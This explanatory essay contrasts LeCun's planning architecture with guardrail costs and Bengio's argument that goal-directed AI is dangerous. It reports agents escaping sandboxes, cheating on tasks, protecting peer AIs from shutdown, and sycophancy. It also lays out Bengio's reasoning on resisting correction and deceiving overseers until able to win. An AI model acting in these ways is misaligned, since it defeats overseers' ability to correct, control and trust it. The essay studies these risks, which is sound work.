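# Optimization at inference time: LeCun's case for control and Bengio's case for danger

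## What it means for a system to optimize while it runs

Optimization at inference time is a search that an AI system runs while people are using it. The system compares possible next actions and picks the one that scores best against a stated objective, much as a satnav compares routes and suggests the quickest. Machine learning lets the system use past data to predict where each action would lead. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), disagree about whether powerful AI should work this way.

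Yann LeCun, formerly a chief AI scientist at Meta, is executive chairman of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is co-president and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, 2026).

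LeCun holds that a system which searches for actions that minimize a cost function is controllable because its designers write that function, including its guardrails. In a talk he gave while at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". Bengio holds that the pursuit of goals is itself the source of the danger, because a capable system working toward an objective will exploit whatever its designers failed to specify, pick up subgoals nobody requested and come to resist correction. He proposes a predictor with no goals, called the Scientist AI. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero intends such a system to watch other AI models, judge what they do and block them where necessary.

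### Searching for weights and searching for actions

Optimization can happen while a neural network is being trained or while it is in use. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, to reduce its errors on example data. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and people give the network new inputs and use its outputs. This period of use is called inference time. Every trained network is a product of optimization over weights, but only some systems also search over possible actions at inference time, with their weights fixed.

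Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun among the co-authors, built a small system in which training and search are easy to tell apart. Its network has about 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The training data are recordings of simple simulated tasks, such as an arm moving a cube, and they contain only images and actions, with no scores and no statement of what the task is. Training pushes down the error in the network's guess at a compressed description of the next image. (It also needs a term that keeps the descriptions of different images spread out, since otherwise the network could predict perfectly by describing every image identically.)

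The experimenters specify the task only at inference time, by supplying a goal image, such as a block in its target position. An algorithm then searches for actions that the network predicts will lead to that state. The weights do not change during the search, and a new goal image produces new behaviour without further training.

### The planner and its parts

A world model is a learned model that predicts what state follows from a state and an action, a pattern LeCun gives as "state, action, next state". Others use the term more loosely. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute the definition, and surveys video-game simulators and generators of 3D scenes under the same name. A world model in LeCun's sense does not have to predict everything. In an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022),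 a driver must anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. The model therefore works with a description of the scene that leaves out such details, and the search cannot take into account anything the description omits.

A cost is a number that the system tries to make small. Task costs measure progress on the job, such as minutes until delivery or distance from a goal. A planner is a system that searches at inference time for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

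Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a parcel from a shelf to a packing desk. It can use a direct aisle where people are working, which takes 4 minutes, or a route around them, which takes 6. Its only cost is a task cost of one unit for each minute until the parcel arrives. The world model may correctly predict that the direct aisle has people in it, but nothing in the cost refers to people, so the totals are 4 and 6, and the robot takes the 4-minute route.

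The general rule comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper that sets out his design. Write s₀ for the present state, a₁ to aₙ for a sequence of n actions, C for the cost and Pred for the world model. The planner chooses

(â₁, …, âₙ) = arg min over (a₁, …, aₙ) of { C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ) }, where sₜ = Pred(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

"Arg min" means the sequence of actions that makes the sum in braces as small as possible. In the second part, the world model computes each predicted state from the state before it and the action between them.

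Planners of this kind usually apply the rule again and again rather than once. Control engineers have used the procedure, model predictive control, since the 1950s, as LeCun points out. For the warehouse robot one cycle goes like this:

1. The world model predicts the states that each candidate sequence of actions would produce: the parcel on the desk after 4 minutes by the aisle, or after 6 by the outer route.
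2. The cost function scores each predicted sequence, here 4 and 6.
3. The planner chooses the sequence with the lowest total.
4. The robot executes only the first action, one minute's drive into the aisle.
5. Its sensors report where things now stand, and the planner starts again from there.

Replanning matters because the world does not always match the prediction. Suppose that after the first minute the robot's camera picks up a pallet lying across the aisle. The world model now predicts no way through. The remaining route takes 1 minute back and 6 minutes around, at a cost of 7, so the robot turns back, even though no programmer wrote a rule about pallets. LeCun argues for objectives over scripted behaviour because a script can fail when conditions change, while a system with an objective can find another way to meet it. But the search treats a pallet that somebody dropped the same as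 a barrier that somebody put up on purpose, unless the cost distinguishes them. Much of the dispute with Bengio is about this problem.

Real planners have to search far more than two candidate action sequences. LeCun prefers to use gradients. If the world model and the cost are both differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each action would affect the total cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. Maes and colleagues instead use a sampling planner, which starts with random action sequences, keeps the ones that score best, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot can't move until the search finishes, so speed matters. Maes and colleagues report planning up to 48 times faster than with world models built on large pretrained vision networks.

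Short and long planning horizons both have drawbacks. With a horizon of 3 minutes, both of the robot's routes have a cost of 3, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. A longer horizon takes more computation, and errors accumulate as the world model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions, which is why Maes and colleagues execute only the first few actions before replanning. To compensate for a short horizon, LeCun proposes a critic, a learned module that estimates the cost still to come.

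Designers write only part of the cost that LeCun's planner minimizes. They write a hard-wired part that training cannot alter. The cost also includes a forecast of that part from a critic, which is learned, and the forecast may be wrong. This is why the cost can be described as either known or learned. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, distinguish the design from reinforcement learning, which learns from trial and reward, partly because "the cost function is known". LeCun's 2022 paper distinguishes it from classical control because the world model and the cost function are learned.

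The form of the cost function also matters. Maes and colleagues score only the last predicted state, by its distance from the goal, instead of summing a cost over every state along the way. A warehouse robot that did the same with a 6-minute horizon would score the two routes equally, since both end with the parcel on the desk.

### Policies, and systems that can run either way

A policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions, with no explicit search. A warehouse robot running on a policy would turn a camera image into a steering command in a single pass. If its training had rewarded fast deliveries, it would probably use the direct aisle, as the planner does, but it would not compare the costs of different routes while running. Editing the planner's cost function changes the robot's behavior the next time it plans. Changing a policy's behavior generally takes more training, unless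 its designers gave it an input for adjusting that behavior.

LeCun's proposed agent contains both a policy, which he calls "Mode-1", and a planner, which he calls "Mode-2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thought and slow deliberation. In his account, an agent that learns a policy without a world model can find out how its actions affect the cost only by trying them in the real world, which is slow and can be dangerous. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down in a bend, while a human beginner can foresee the skid. Planning, however, ties up the agent's one world model, so the agent can attend to only one complex task at a time.

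LeCun suggests training a policy to copy the actions the planner chooses. This amortizes the search, because the agent does the heavy computation during training and replaces it with one fast pass at inference time. The policy can also supply a first guess that the planner then improves. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single model that can act directly as a policy or plan by scoring sampled actions with its learned dynamics.

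It is therefore risky to classify a system by its components. Maes and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that some researchers use a world model only to train a policy on simulated futures, then run the policy without it. Such a system owes its behaviour to a world model, but it is not a planner, because it does not search over predicted outcomes while it runs.

### Probabilities without a choice

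The warehouse example so far assumes that each action leads to one predictable state. LeCun makes the same simplification in describing his planning steps, but adds that in real situations a single action may lead to any of several states. A planner can then minimize expected cost, which is the average cost of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities should change as evidence comes in.

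A posterior is the set of probabilities that results from updating prior beliefs on the data. Suppose a pallet blocks the direct aisle on 20 days in 100. A ceiling camera raises an alert on 18 of those 20 days, and raises a false alert on 8 of the other 80. The aisle is therefore blocked on 18 of the 26 days with an alert. Before any alert, the probability of a blocked aisle is 20%. After an alert, the posterior probability is 18 out of 26, or about 69%.

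To choose a route, a planner has to combine the 69% probability that the aisle is blocked after an alert with the travel times. The direct route takes 4 minutes if the aisle is clear and 8 if the robot has to drive in, turn back and go around. Given only the 20% prior, the expected time is 4.8 minutes, so the planner chooses the direct route over the 6-minute detour. After an alert, the expected time rises to about 6.8 minutes, so it chooses the detour.

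A pure predictor would only output the 69% figure, and the figure would be the same whether a blocked aisle helped or harmed anyone. Bengio's Scientist AI is a proposal to build a very capable system that only makes predictions of this kind.

### Where today's AI agents fit

Most systems now called AI agents follow neither blueprint. Their core is a large language model, a network that developers first train to predict text. They then train it further on human ratings of its answers or, when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, on automatic checks of whether it works. LeCun and Manyika describe how this stage adjusts the weights so that good outputs score higher. This optimization happens during training. Afterwards, the model runs as a policy that takes in the text so far and outputs the next piece. LeCun says, "There's no search in a pure LLM." He makes an exception for systems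 that generate many candidate answers and have a separate network pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search.

Current agents also reason at length before they act. They write intermediate text in which they may list options, predict what each would lead to and abandon a plan halfway. Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that most machine-learning systems take a constant number of computational steps between input and output, and that they cannot reason or plan. That description is out of date for these agents. Their written reasoning can look a lot like planning, and for some purposes it may be fair to call it that. But the same learned network produces the options, the predictions and the standard for choosing between options. LeCun's argument relies on a separate cost function that a designer can read or edit, and these agents don't have one. They are also not predictors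 in Bengio's sense, since they take actions and their training favoured outputs that got good results.

Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, starts from recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment, cheated on assigned tasks and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". LeCun attributes the recent security incidents to engineering failures, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. Both men are talking about learned policies that reason in words, so the record of these agents alone cannot show whether a planner with a written cost would behave better or worse.

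## LeCun's case: written costs make a planner controllable

LeCun's 2022 position paper describes the design on which he bases his claim of control. He called the paper a vision rather than a scholarly work in the usual sense, and said that other researchers had already formulated almost all of its ideas. The paper is mainly about how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do. Safety is more prominent in his later talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) described systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

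### Six modules and one number

The agent has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator. When the warehouse robot gets an order to carry a parcel to the packing desk, the configurator prepares the other modules for the job. It might set perception to track people, pallets and the desk and to ignore the labels on the boxes, since only a small part of any scene matters to a given task. Perception then estimates the current state from the camera images.

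The planning cycle then runs as before. The actor proposes and revises actions, and the cost module reduces the predicted states to one number. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

LeCun calls the number the agent's energy and describes it as a measure of "discomfort". For a state s it has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which forecasts the intrinsic cost still to come. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

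IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

A robot's intrinsic terms could rise when it is hit, exposed to dangerous heat or low on battery. LeCun also lists terms for curiosity, for human company and praise, and for finding people's pain unpleasant. He compares the last of these to empathy in social animals.

LeCun does not let training change the intrinsic cost terms because, if learning could alter an agent's basic drives, its behaviour might collapse or drift in a bad direction. He also rules out changing them from outside. The weights on these terms are less secure, because the configurator sets them so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. A safety term with a weight of zero has no effect, even if the term itself is permanent. Designers who wanted a guardrail to stay in effect would have to prevent the configurator from changing its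 weight.

The critic learns from stored experience. Suppose that at 10:00 the robot's battery is at 15% and its intrinsic cost is 0, and that at 10:30 it stands in an aisle with a flat battery and a cost of 20. Training takes the earlier state s at time τ and the cost a delay δ later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

(IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ))²

After enough such cases, the critic returns a high number for a nearly empty battery. A planner can then account for the flat battery while simulating only the next few minutes instead of the next half hour.

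This affects one advantage LeCun claims, that designers can change the objective without retraining. The claim holds for the part of the cost that the planner computes directly from predicted states. But if the designers add an intrinsic term for noise near the offices, the critic's forecasts will reflect only the old terms until it has trained on states scored with the new one.

### A guardrail cost for every predicted state

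LeCun's more recent diagrams divide the objective differently, into the task and the guardrails. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, has a two-step plan with a guardrail cost at each step and a task cost for the outcome. For a plan of n steps with m guardrails, the total looks like this:

J = T(sₙ) + the sum, over every step t from 1 to n, of { w₁G₁(sₜ) + … + wₘGₘ(sₜ) }

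T is the task cost, which here depends only on the final state. Each G is a guardrail cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and each w is that guardrail's weight. Most guardrails would presumably belong in the fixed, intrinsic part of the 2022 design, while the task changes from job to job.

The guardrails have to cover every predicted state because harm done along the way may not show in the last one. If a robot hits someone's ankle while delivering a parcel, the plan still ends with the parcel on a desk.

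LeCun wants the same arrangement to work on several levels. His example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The upper level of the planner works out that he needs to reach the airport. The distance to the airport then becomes the cost for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. The planner is therefore designed to set subgoals that no person typed in. LeCun's diagram of this multi-level planner also includes guardrails, and he relies on them to keep the agent's ways of reaching those subgoals acceptable.

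### Penalties and limits

A search can have soft or hard guardrails. A soft guardrail adds a penalty to the total, as in the formula above. With a hard guardrail, the planner minimizes the task cost alone, but only among plans whose predicted risk stays under a limit.

Suppose the direct aisle has a 0.02 chance of hitting someone and the outer route has none. The travel costs are still 4 and 6. The aisle's expected penalty is 0.02 times the weight on collisions.

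| Rule | Direct aisle | Outer route | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 4 | 6 | Direct aisle |
| Penalty weight of 50 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 | Direct aisle |
| Penalty weight of 200 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 | Outer route |
| Collision chance of at most 0.01 | Excluded | 6 | Outer route |

With a collision weight of 50, the robot drives down the risky aisle despite its guardrail. That weight makes avoiding one collision worth 50 minutes of delay. The two routes tie at a weight of 100, and any higher weight sends the robot around. But even a weight of 200 protects people only while the detour is short. If roadworks stretch the outer route to 9 minutes, the robot takes the aisle again, because the aisle's total, including the collision penalty, is 8. The hard limit excludes the aisle however long the detour takes.

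Hard limits also cause problems. If the outer route closes, no plan satisfies the limit, so the designers must decide in advance what the robot does in that case. The right choice depends on the setting, since standing still is reasonable in a warehouse but not on a motorway.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each predicted state or to the whole journey. Suppose the risk in the aisle is 0.005 in each of the 4 minutes. Every predicted state then passes a limit of 0.01, but the whole journey, at 0.02, does not. A soft penalty avoids this problem because it adds up the risks along the way. Even a limit on whole journeys does not cap the total risk across journeys. A robot with a risk of 0.009 per delivery never breaks the rule, yet over 100 independent deliveries it has about a 60% chance of at least one collision.

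LeCun's wording includes both soft costs and hard limits. The 2022 paper uses a weighted sum, which is the soft version. The Brown slides label the guardrails as costs but add that they "implement safety constraints". On its website, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI Labs promises planning "subject to safety guardrails", which is how an engineer would describe a hard limit. A hard limit supports a stronger promise of safety, because under a weighted sum a valuable enough task can always outweigh a guardrail.

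The choice also affects how the planner searches. A hard limit creates a jump, since a plan with a risk of 0.0099 is acceptable and one with 0.0101 is not, and the gradient methods LeCun prefers work best on smooth costs. He acknowledges that jumps may call for other kinds of search. A planner that samples many candidate plans can discard the ones over the limit. Another option is to raise the penalty weight until the best plan complies, which in the robot's case happens just above 100. Control engineers have long given planners hard limits, such as a maximum reactor temperature. LeCun adds a learned model of the world, and the limit is only as good as that model's estimate of the risk. If the model estimates the aisle's risk at 0.005 instead of 0.02, the robot may use it. A search for low-cost plans may also favour those whose risks the model underestimates.

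### Planning for the average and for the worst

The table uses expected, or average, costs. A more cautious planner could assume the worst. LeCun's world model can predict several next states for the same action, with an extra variable, z, standing for whatever the agent does not know. The world may be random, the description of the present state may be incomplete, or the model may have had too little training. With J(a, z) for the total cost of plan a when the unknowns take the values z, the two rules are:

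- Average case: choose the plan a with the lowest average of J(a, z) over the possible values of z.
- Worst case: choose the plan a whose highest J(a, z) is lowest.

At a weight of 50, the average-case planner takes the aisle at a cost of 5. The worst-case planner assumes that the collision happens, which raises the aisle's cost to 54, so it drives around at a cost of 6. It would do so at any weight above 2, so the designers no longer have to get the weight nearly right.

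The worst case depends heavily on which outcomes the model counts as possible. If the outer route has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, its worst case becomes 6 + 50 = 56, against 54 for the aisle, and the worst-case planner sends the robot back among the people. The rule is meant to be cautious, but it ignores the difference between a collision probability of 0.02 in the aisle and 0.000001 on the outer route. Designers can exclude outcomes below some probability, but then they are choosing a threshold again. Worst-case planning is easier to justify where an opponent picks the outcome, and LeCun says that prediction is especially hard in a world with other intelligent agents that may be adversarial.

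### The case against fine-tuning

The argument for control is that a planner chooses deliberate actions only by how well they score on its objective. Neither similar examples in its training data nor a cleverly phrased request can make it choose an action that doesn't score well. Designers who dislike what it does can inspect the objective's terms, change one and run the search again. In his Brown slides, LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which map a situation directly to an action and, in his view, have no way to imagine the action's effects.

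Developers mostly control language models by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good answers. LeCun objects that the examples can never cover every prompt. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that the number of possible questions is infinite and that having experts write answers for more and more of them gets "ridiculously expensive". On prompts that training did not cover, a system that had seemed brilliant may produce nonsense. He was talking about reliability, but the same reasoning applies to safety. If a model has learned from a finite set of examples to refuse dangerous requests, nobody can be sure what it will do with a request unlike any of them. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview with LeCun, has a chapter headed "AI safety by construction, not fine-tuning".

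A developer of language models could also put a written rule between the model and the world, by having a separate program check every output and block the bad ones. But this filter can only reject outputs. If it blocks the direct aisle, the robot is left without a plan, whereas a guardrail inside the search leads it to the outer route. LeCun's arrangement has the advantage that the planner can look for the best action that respects the rule, at least where the rule refers to something the world model predicts well.

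That condition limits the argument about the long tail, though. A guardrail applies to every predicted state, including states no engineer thought of, but the predictions come from a network that also trained on a finite sample. LeCun's 2022 paper says that the quality of a world model will depend greatly on the diversity of what it observes in training. A robot that has never seen a person lying on the floor may predict a clear aisle, in which case the collision cost is zero and the guardrail doesn't stop the robot. So training a planner still has a coverage problem, but it has to cover situations rather than prompts. LeCun can fairly reply that situations are easier to cover, because a world model learns from raw recordings and needs no expert to write the right answer for each. Only tests can show how much easier, and whether that is enough for the rare cases that matter most.

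LeCun also wants to keep trial and error from changing the objective. At Brown, he advised fellow researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use it only when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. Even then, reinforcement learning should adjust the world model or the critic. Experience could therefore correct the agent's predictions about the aisle, but it could not reduce the objective's penalty for collisions.

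LeCun does not claim that designers will get the guardrails right the first time. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him comparing AI to cars and airplanes, which engineers made safe through "a process of iterative refinement". He says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. A written cost suits this way of working because designers can learn from every accident which term to add or reweight. The comparison assumes that early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to correct, which Bengio doubts. According to the post, LeCun also agrees with many safety researchers that today's language models are uncontrollable, but he thinks they are too weak to be a threat.

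He has kept to that position through the incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. On that account, the agents' instructions contained the task, and the sandboxes were supposed to provide the boundary. LeCun's architecture would put the boundary into the objective. However, his remark also describes a planner, which pursues exactly what its cost specifies. A boundary that the designers forget to write down will not restrain it either.

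### Instincts, submission and empathy

In 2025 LeCun applied the idea to machines smarter than people. Geoffrey Hinton had argued at a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient would fail, and that researchers should instead give them something like a mother's care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his view that engineers should wire AI systems so that they can only act toward specific goals, within strict guardrails. His guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

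LeCun agrees with Hinton only in part, since the first guardrail on LeCun's list is the one Hinton had just said would not work. LeCun does not think greater intelligence would by itself loosen human control. In the conversation with Manyika, he says he expects AI to serve scientists as a staff of research assistants that may be better than the scientists at individual problems, and that "we will still be their boss".

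LeCun expects fixed objectives to hold because he thinks they would work like instincts. Evolution hard-wired parents to care for their offspring and sometimes to defer to them, and guardrails would do the same for a machine. In his 2022 paper, he had already likened the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotions. He argues that such drives can extend beyond their original purpose, since people and many other species also protect helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

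The comparison has some force as an existence proof, because human parents are far more intelligent than their infants and mostly do look after them, though nobody trained each parent on a list of situations. But instincts behave like soft guardrails, which hunger, fear and ambition sometimes override. The kindness to kittens is also a side effect, though a pleasant one. It shows that a fixed drive can produce behaviour nobody would have predicted from its origin, and a designer of guardrails would want to avoid such surprises.

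The items on the list also differ in how hard they are to write. A rule about swinging a knife can refer to predicted distances between an arm and a body. Submission and empathy refer to what people want and how they feel, which no sensor measures directly. LeCun's 2022 suggestion of a low cost for "perceiving joy in nearby humans" needs a learned perception module that can tell joy from a polite smile. Even if the cost term is immutable, what it responds to depends on training. LeCun also allows for learned objectives, and one of the four ways he lists to specify an agent's behaviour is to have it watch expert teachers and infer their objective. That might be the practical way to get something like empathy, but the designer would not have written the resulting objective.

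### What researchers have built so far

LeCun's Brown slides present four working planners of the general type: DINO-WM (2024), DINO-World (2025), V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) and LeWorldModel (2026), the small system by Maes and colleagues. All four make their predictions in a compressed description of the scene rather than in pixels. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for networks that learn such descriptions and predict within them.

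V-JEPA 2-AC shows most clearly how LeCun hopes to do without labelled examples. Its underlying network, V-JEPA 2, was trained on a million hours of video and a million images, all unlabelled. It learns by predicting the description of a complete video from a version with parts hidden or corrupted. This teaches it a good deal about how the parts of a scene relate, but nothing about what a robot's own movements do. AC stands for "action-conditioned". This version takes an action along with the present state and predicts the next state, so a planner can use it to compare possible movements.

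Much like LeWorldModel, DINO-WM plans toward a target picture by minimizing the distance between the final predicted description and the target's description. A pretrained image network produces these descriptions.

These planners support part of LeCun's case, since on simple jobs they can be given a new task just by changing the target. They don't test his guardrails. The Brown lecture includes guardrails in its diagrams of the general architecture, but the cost functions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel measure only distance to the goal. A person's hand between the gripper and the block would affect such a planner's choice of plan only if it changed how closely the final scene matched the target. Success at reaching targets is therefore no evidence that a guardrail would hold when the plan that gets closest to the target breaks it.

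LeCun acknowledges that the technology is immature. The same slides say that current robots are far worse than a house cat at planning complex actions, and his 2022 paper named designing and training world models as the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. His company, AMI Labs, has money to work on this problem, having raised over $1 billion according to Brown University (2026). AMI Labs' website lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. A direct test of the safety claim would give a planner with a learned world model a written guardrail and a task that is easier to finish by breaking it, then count the violations, especially in scenes unlike those it trained on.

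## Bengio's case: pursuing goals is the source of the danger

Suppose one of today's small planners passed that test and finished its task without once breaking the guardrail. On Bengio's argument, the result would be weak evidence about a stronger planner, because a stronger search can find plans that satisfy the guardrail as written and still do harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the argument in plain words, without equations. In steps, it runs:

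1. Designers cannot state exactly what they want.
2. The better a system optimizes, the more fully it exploits the gap between what they stated and what they want.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more of its surroundings.
4. So a capable system with a flawed goal has reason to resist people who try to switch it off or correct it.

Bengio and colleagues support the first step by comparing objectives to laws. It is hard to write a law without loopholes, and people with something to gain work hard to find them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every possible case. Even a perfectly stated objective might not be enough, because a network can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example,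 if the packing desk always stood under a blue lamp during training, a robot may have learned to drive to blue lamps, and nobody will notice until somebody moves the lamp.

The second step is a Goodhart effect, in which a stand-in for the true objective stops matching it when optimized hard. A small ambiguity in a safety instruction can cause serious harm once an AI has a lot of computing power for planning. Suppose the warehouse robot's guardrail penalizes contact with people. A weak planner drives around them, but a stronger one might find that driving at them at full speed makes them jump aside, clearing the aisle without contact.

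The third step is about instrumental subgoals, which are goals that help achieve other goals. A robot can't deliver anything while it is switched off, so staying on helps it complete any delivery. The formal results on how far this generalizes all depend on assumptions.

The fourth step covers deception and open conflict as well as a refusal to stop. A system weaker than the people around it would do better to hide its goal than to fight, so it would deceive them first and fight openly only once it could win. LeCun's comparison to cars and airplanes relies on visible failures, but a system that behaves well until it no longer needs to would not give engineers any. Bargaining has a similar weakness, since deals tend to hold only while neither side can be sure of winning.

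In his September 2026 post, Bengio explains that verbs such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for saying that a system that learned by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. He makes no claim about consciousness.

The argument applies both to training and to search at inference time, though each step takes a different form:

| Step | In training | In search at inference time |
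|---|---|---|
| 1. Flawed objective | The reward, or the goal the network learns from it, differs from what designers want | The written cost leaves something out |
| 2. Exploiting the gap | More training finds behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons | A stronger search finds plans that nobody foresaw |
| 3. Survival and control | Training strengthens them wherever they help earn reward | The search selects them if the world model predicts that they lower the cost |
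| 4. Resisting correction | The policy may carry the tendency into use | The plan with the lowest cost may include preventing a shutdown |

Bengio's argument doesn't give a probability of disaster. He told Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that current methods will fail. But he considers even a 1% chance of something going very wrong unacceptable, so reports that AI systems usually behave well don't refute his argument. A critic has to show that one of its steps fails or that the damage would stay limited. However, Bengio's own proposal also has a small probability of failure, so somebody still has to decide what probability is acceptable.

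### Agency in three parts

*The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-authored, sets out LawZero's view of which systems the argument applies to. It argues that the danger grows with a system's agency, which it divides into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and to reason with it. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

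Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances makes a system much safer. A brilliant system with strong goals cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and one with vast affordances has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no goals. Removing intelligence would also work, but it would take away the forecasts and scientific hypotheses that make AI worth building, so they choose to limit goals and affordances instead.

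Limiting only a system's affordances would be simpler, but it is hard to do. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a system inside a sandbox still interacts with its human operators and might influence them. A system that can act only over the internet could also still do a lot, given what human hackers manage and how much of a leader's job a person can do remotely. The agents that got out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 have made this worry more concrete.

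The argument therefore depends mostly on goal-directedness, for which Fornasiere and colleagues set a strict standard. In their example, a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its designers give one category double weight. By that standard, a tumour detector that counts a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm is slightly goal-directed. It isn't dangerous, because it can only flag scans, and an account that treats each part of the danger as a matter of degree can allow for that. But Fornasiere and colleagues offer no scale for measuring the three parts or combining them, so it is hard to know how little goal-directedness would be safe in a system whose intelligence keeps growing.

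### Where unrequested goals come from

In the September post, Bengio says that today's agents get their goals from both stages of their training, first imitating human text and then reinforcement learning. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates their writing reproduces those goals too.

Bengio describes three uses of reinforcement learning. Training on checkable answers teaches the model to reason privately before it replies. In "agentic training", the model learns to complete tasks by using software tools and dealing with people. "Alignment training" rewards whatever human raters approve of, or whatever other AI systems predict the raters would approve of.

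The last of these gives the model a vague target, because raters can be flattered, deceived or kept uninformed. Bengio's everyday example is sycophancy. An answer that tells people what they want to hear often gets a better rating than a true one, so training reinforces flattery that no developer asked for. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

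A tendency toward self-preservation could come from either stage, because it is a common theme in human writing and because staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal. If the tendency comes mainly from imitation, developers might remove it by changing how they present the text. But if it comes mainly from pursuing goals, it could appear in any capable goal-directed system, including a planner that has never processed human text.

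Bengio's main evidence for imitation is "peer preservation", in which AI systems disobey their instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin was surprised that Bengio emphasized imitation so much when companies are deliberately training agents to pursue explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both. He said he could not see how protecting another AI helps an agent reach its own goal, whereas protecting others like oneself is a very human thing to do. *AI Safety* (2026) also offers imitation as a possible explanation for peer preservation.

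The inference is plausible but uncertain. In September, Bengio himself argued that it is rational for reward-seeking agents to cooperate whenever their goals overlap. An agent that benefits from a partner has a reason to keep it running, so peer preservation could come from either source, at least where the agents could be useful to each other.

### How much of this applies to LeCun's planner

LeCun's planner would avoid much of the trouble that Bengio traces to training. Designers write its intrinsic cost, and LeCun wants as little reinforcement learning as possible. A world model trained on videos of people learns to predict them, but the design does not make the planner imitate them. Goals that nobody requested could still enter through the learned parts. The critic may forecast costs wrongly, an objective inferred from expert teachers may include their flaws, and a policy trained to imitate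 the planner will reproduce its mistakes.

The four steps do not depend on imitation or reinforcement learning. A written cost function can be incomplete, and a search can exploit what is missing. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a chess network that instantly proposes a move from a chess program that searches through possible moves, but count both as ways of pursuing a goal. In his September post, Bengio describes today's agents as searching, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and adds that larger models with longer training search better. This description is literally true of LeCun's planner but only loosely true of a language model.

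In the March 2026 text, Fornasiere and colleagues rule out training their predictor with "objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance, as in model-based planning". LeCun's design is model-based planning, but the restriction applies only to training the one component that has to stay neutral, and it does not imply that every planner is dangerous. The definition of goal-directedness is a stronger link to LeCun. A cost function ranks outcomes, so a planner is goal-directed by design, and its safety has to come from limited affordances, limited intelligence or a very good cost function.

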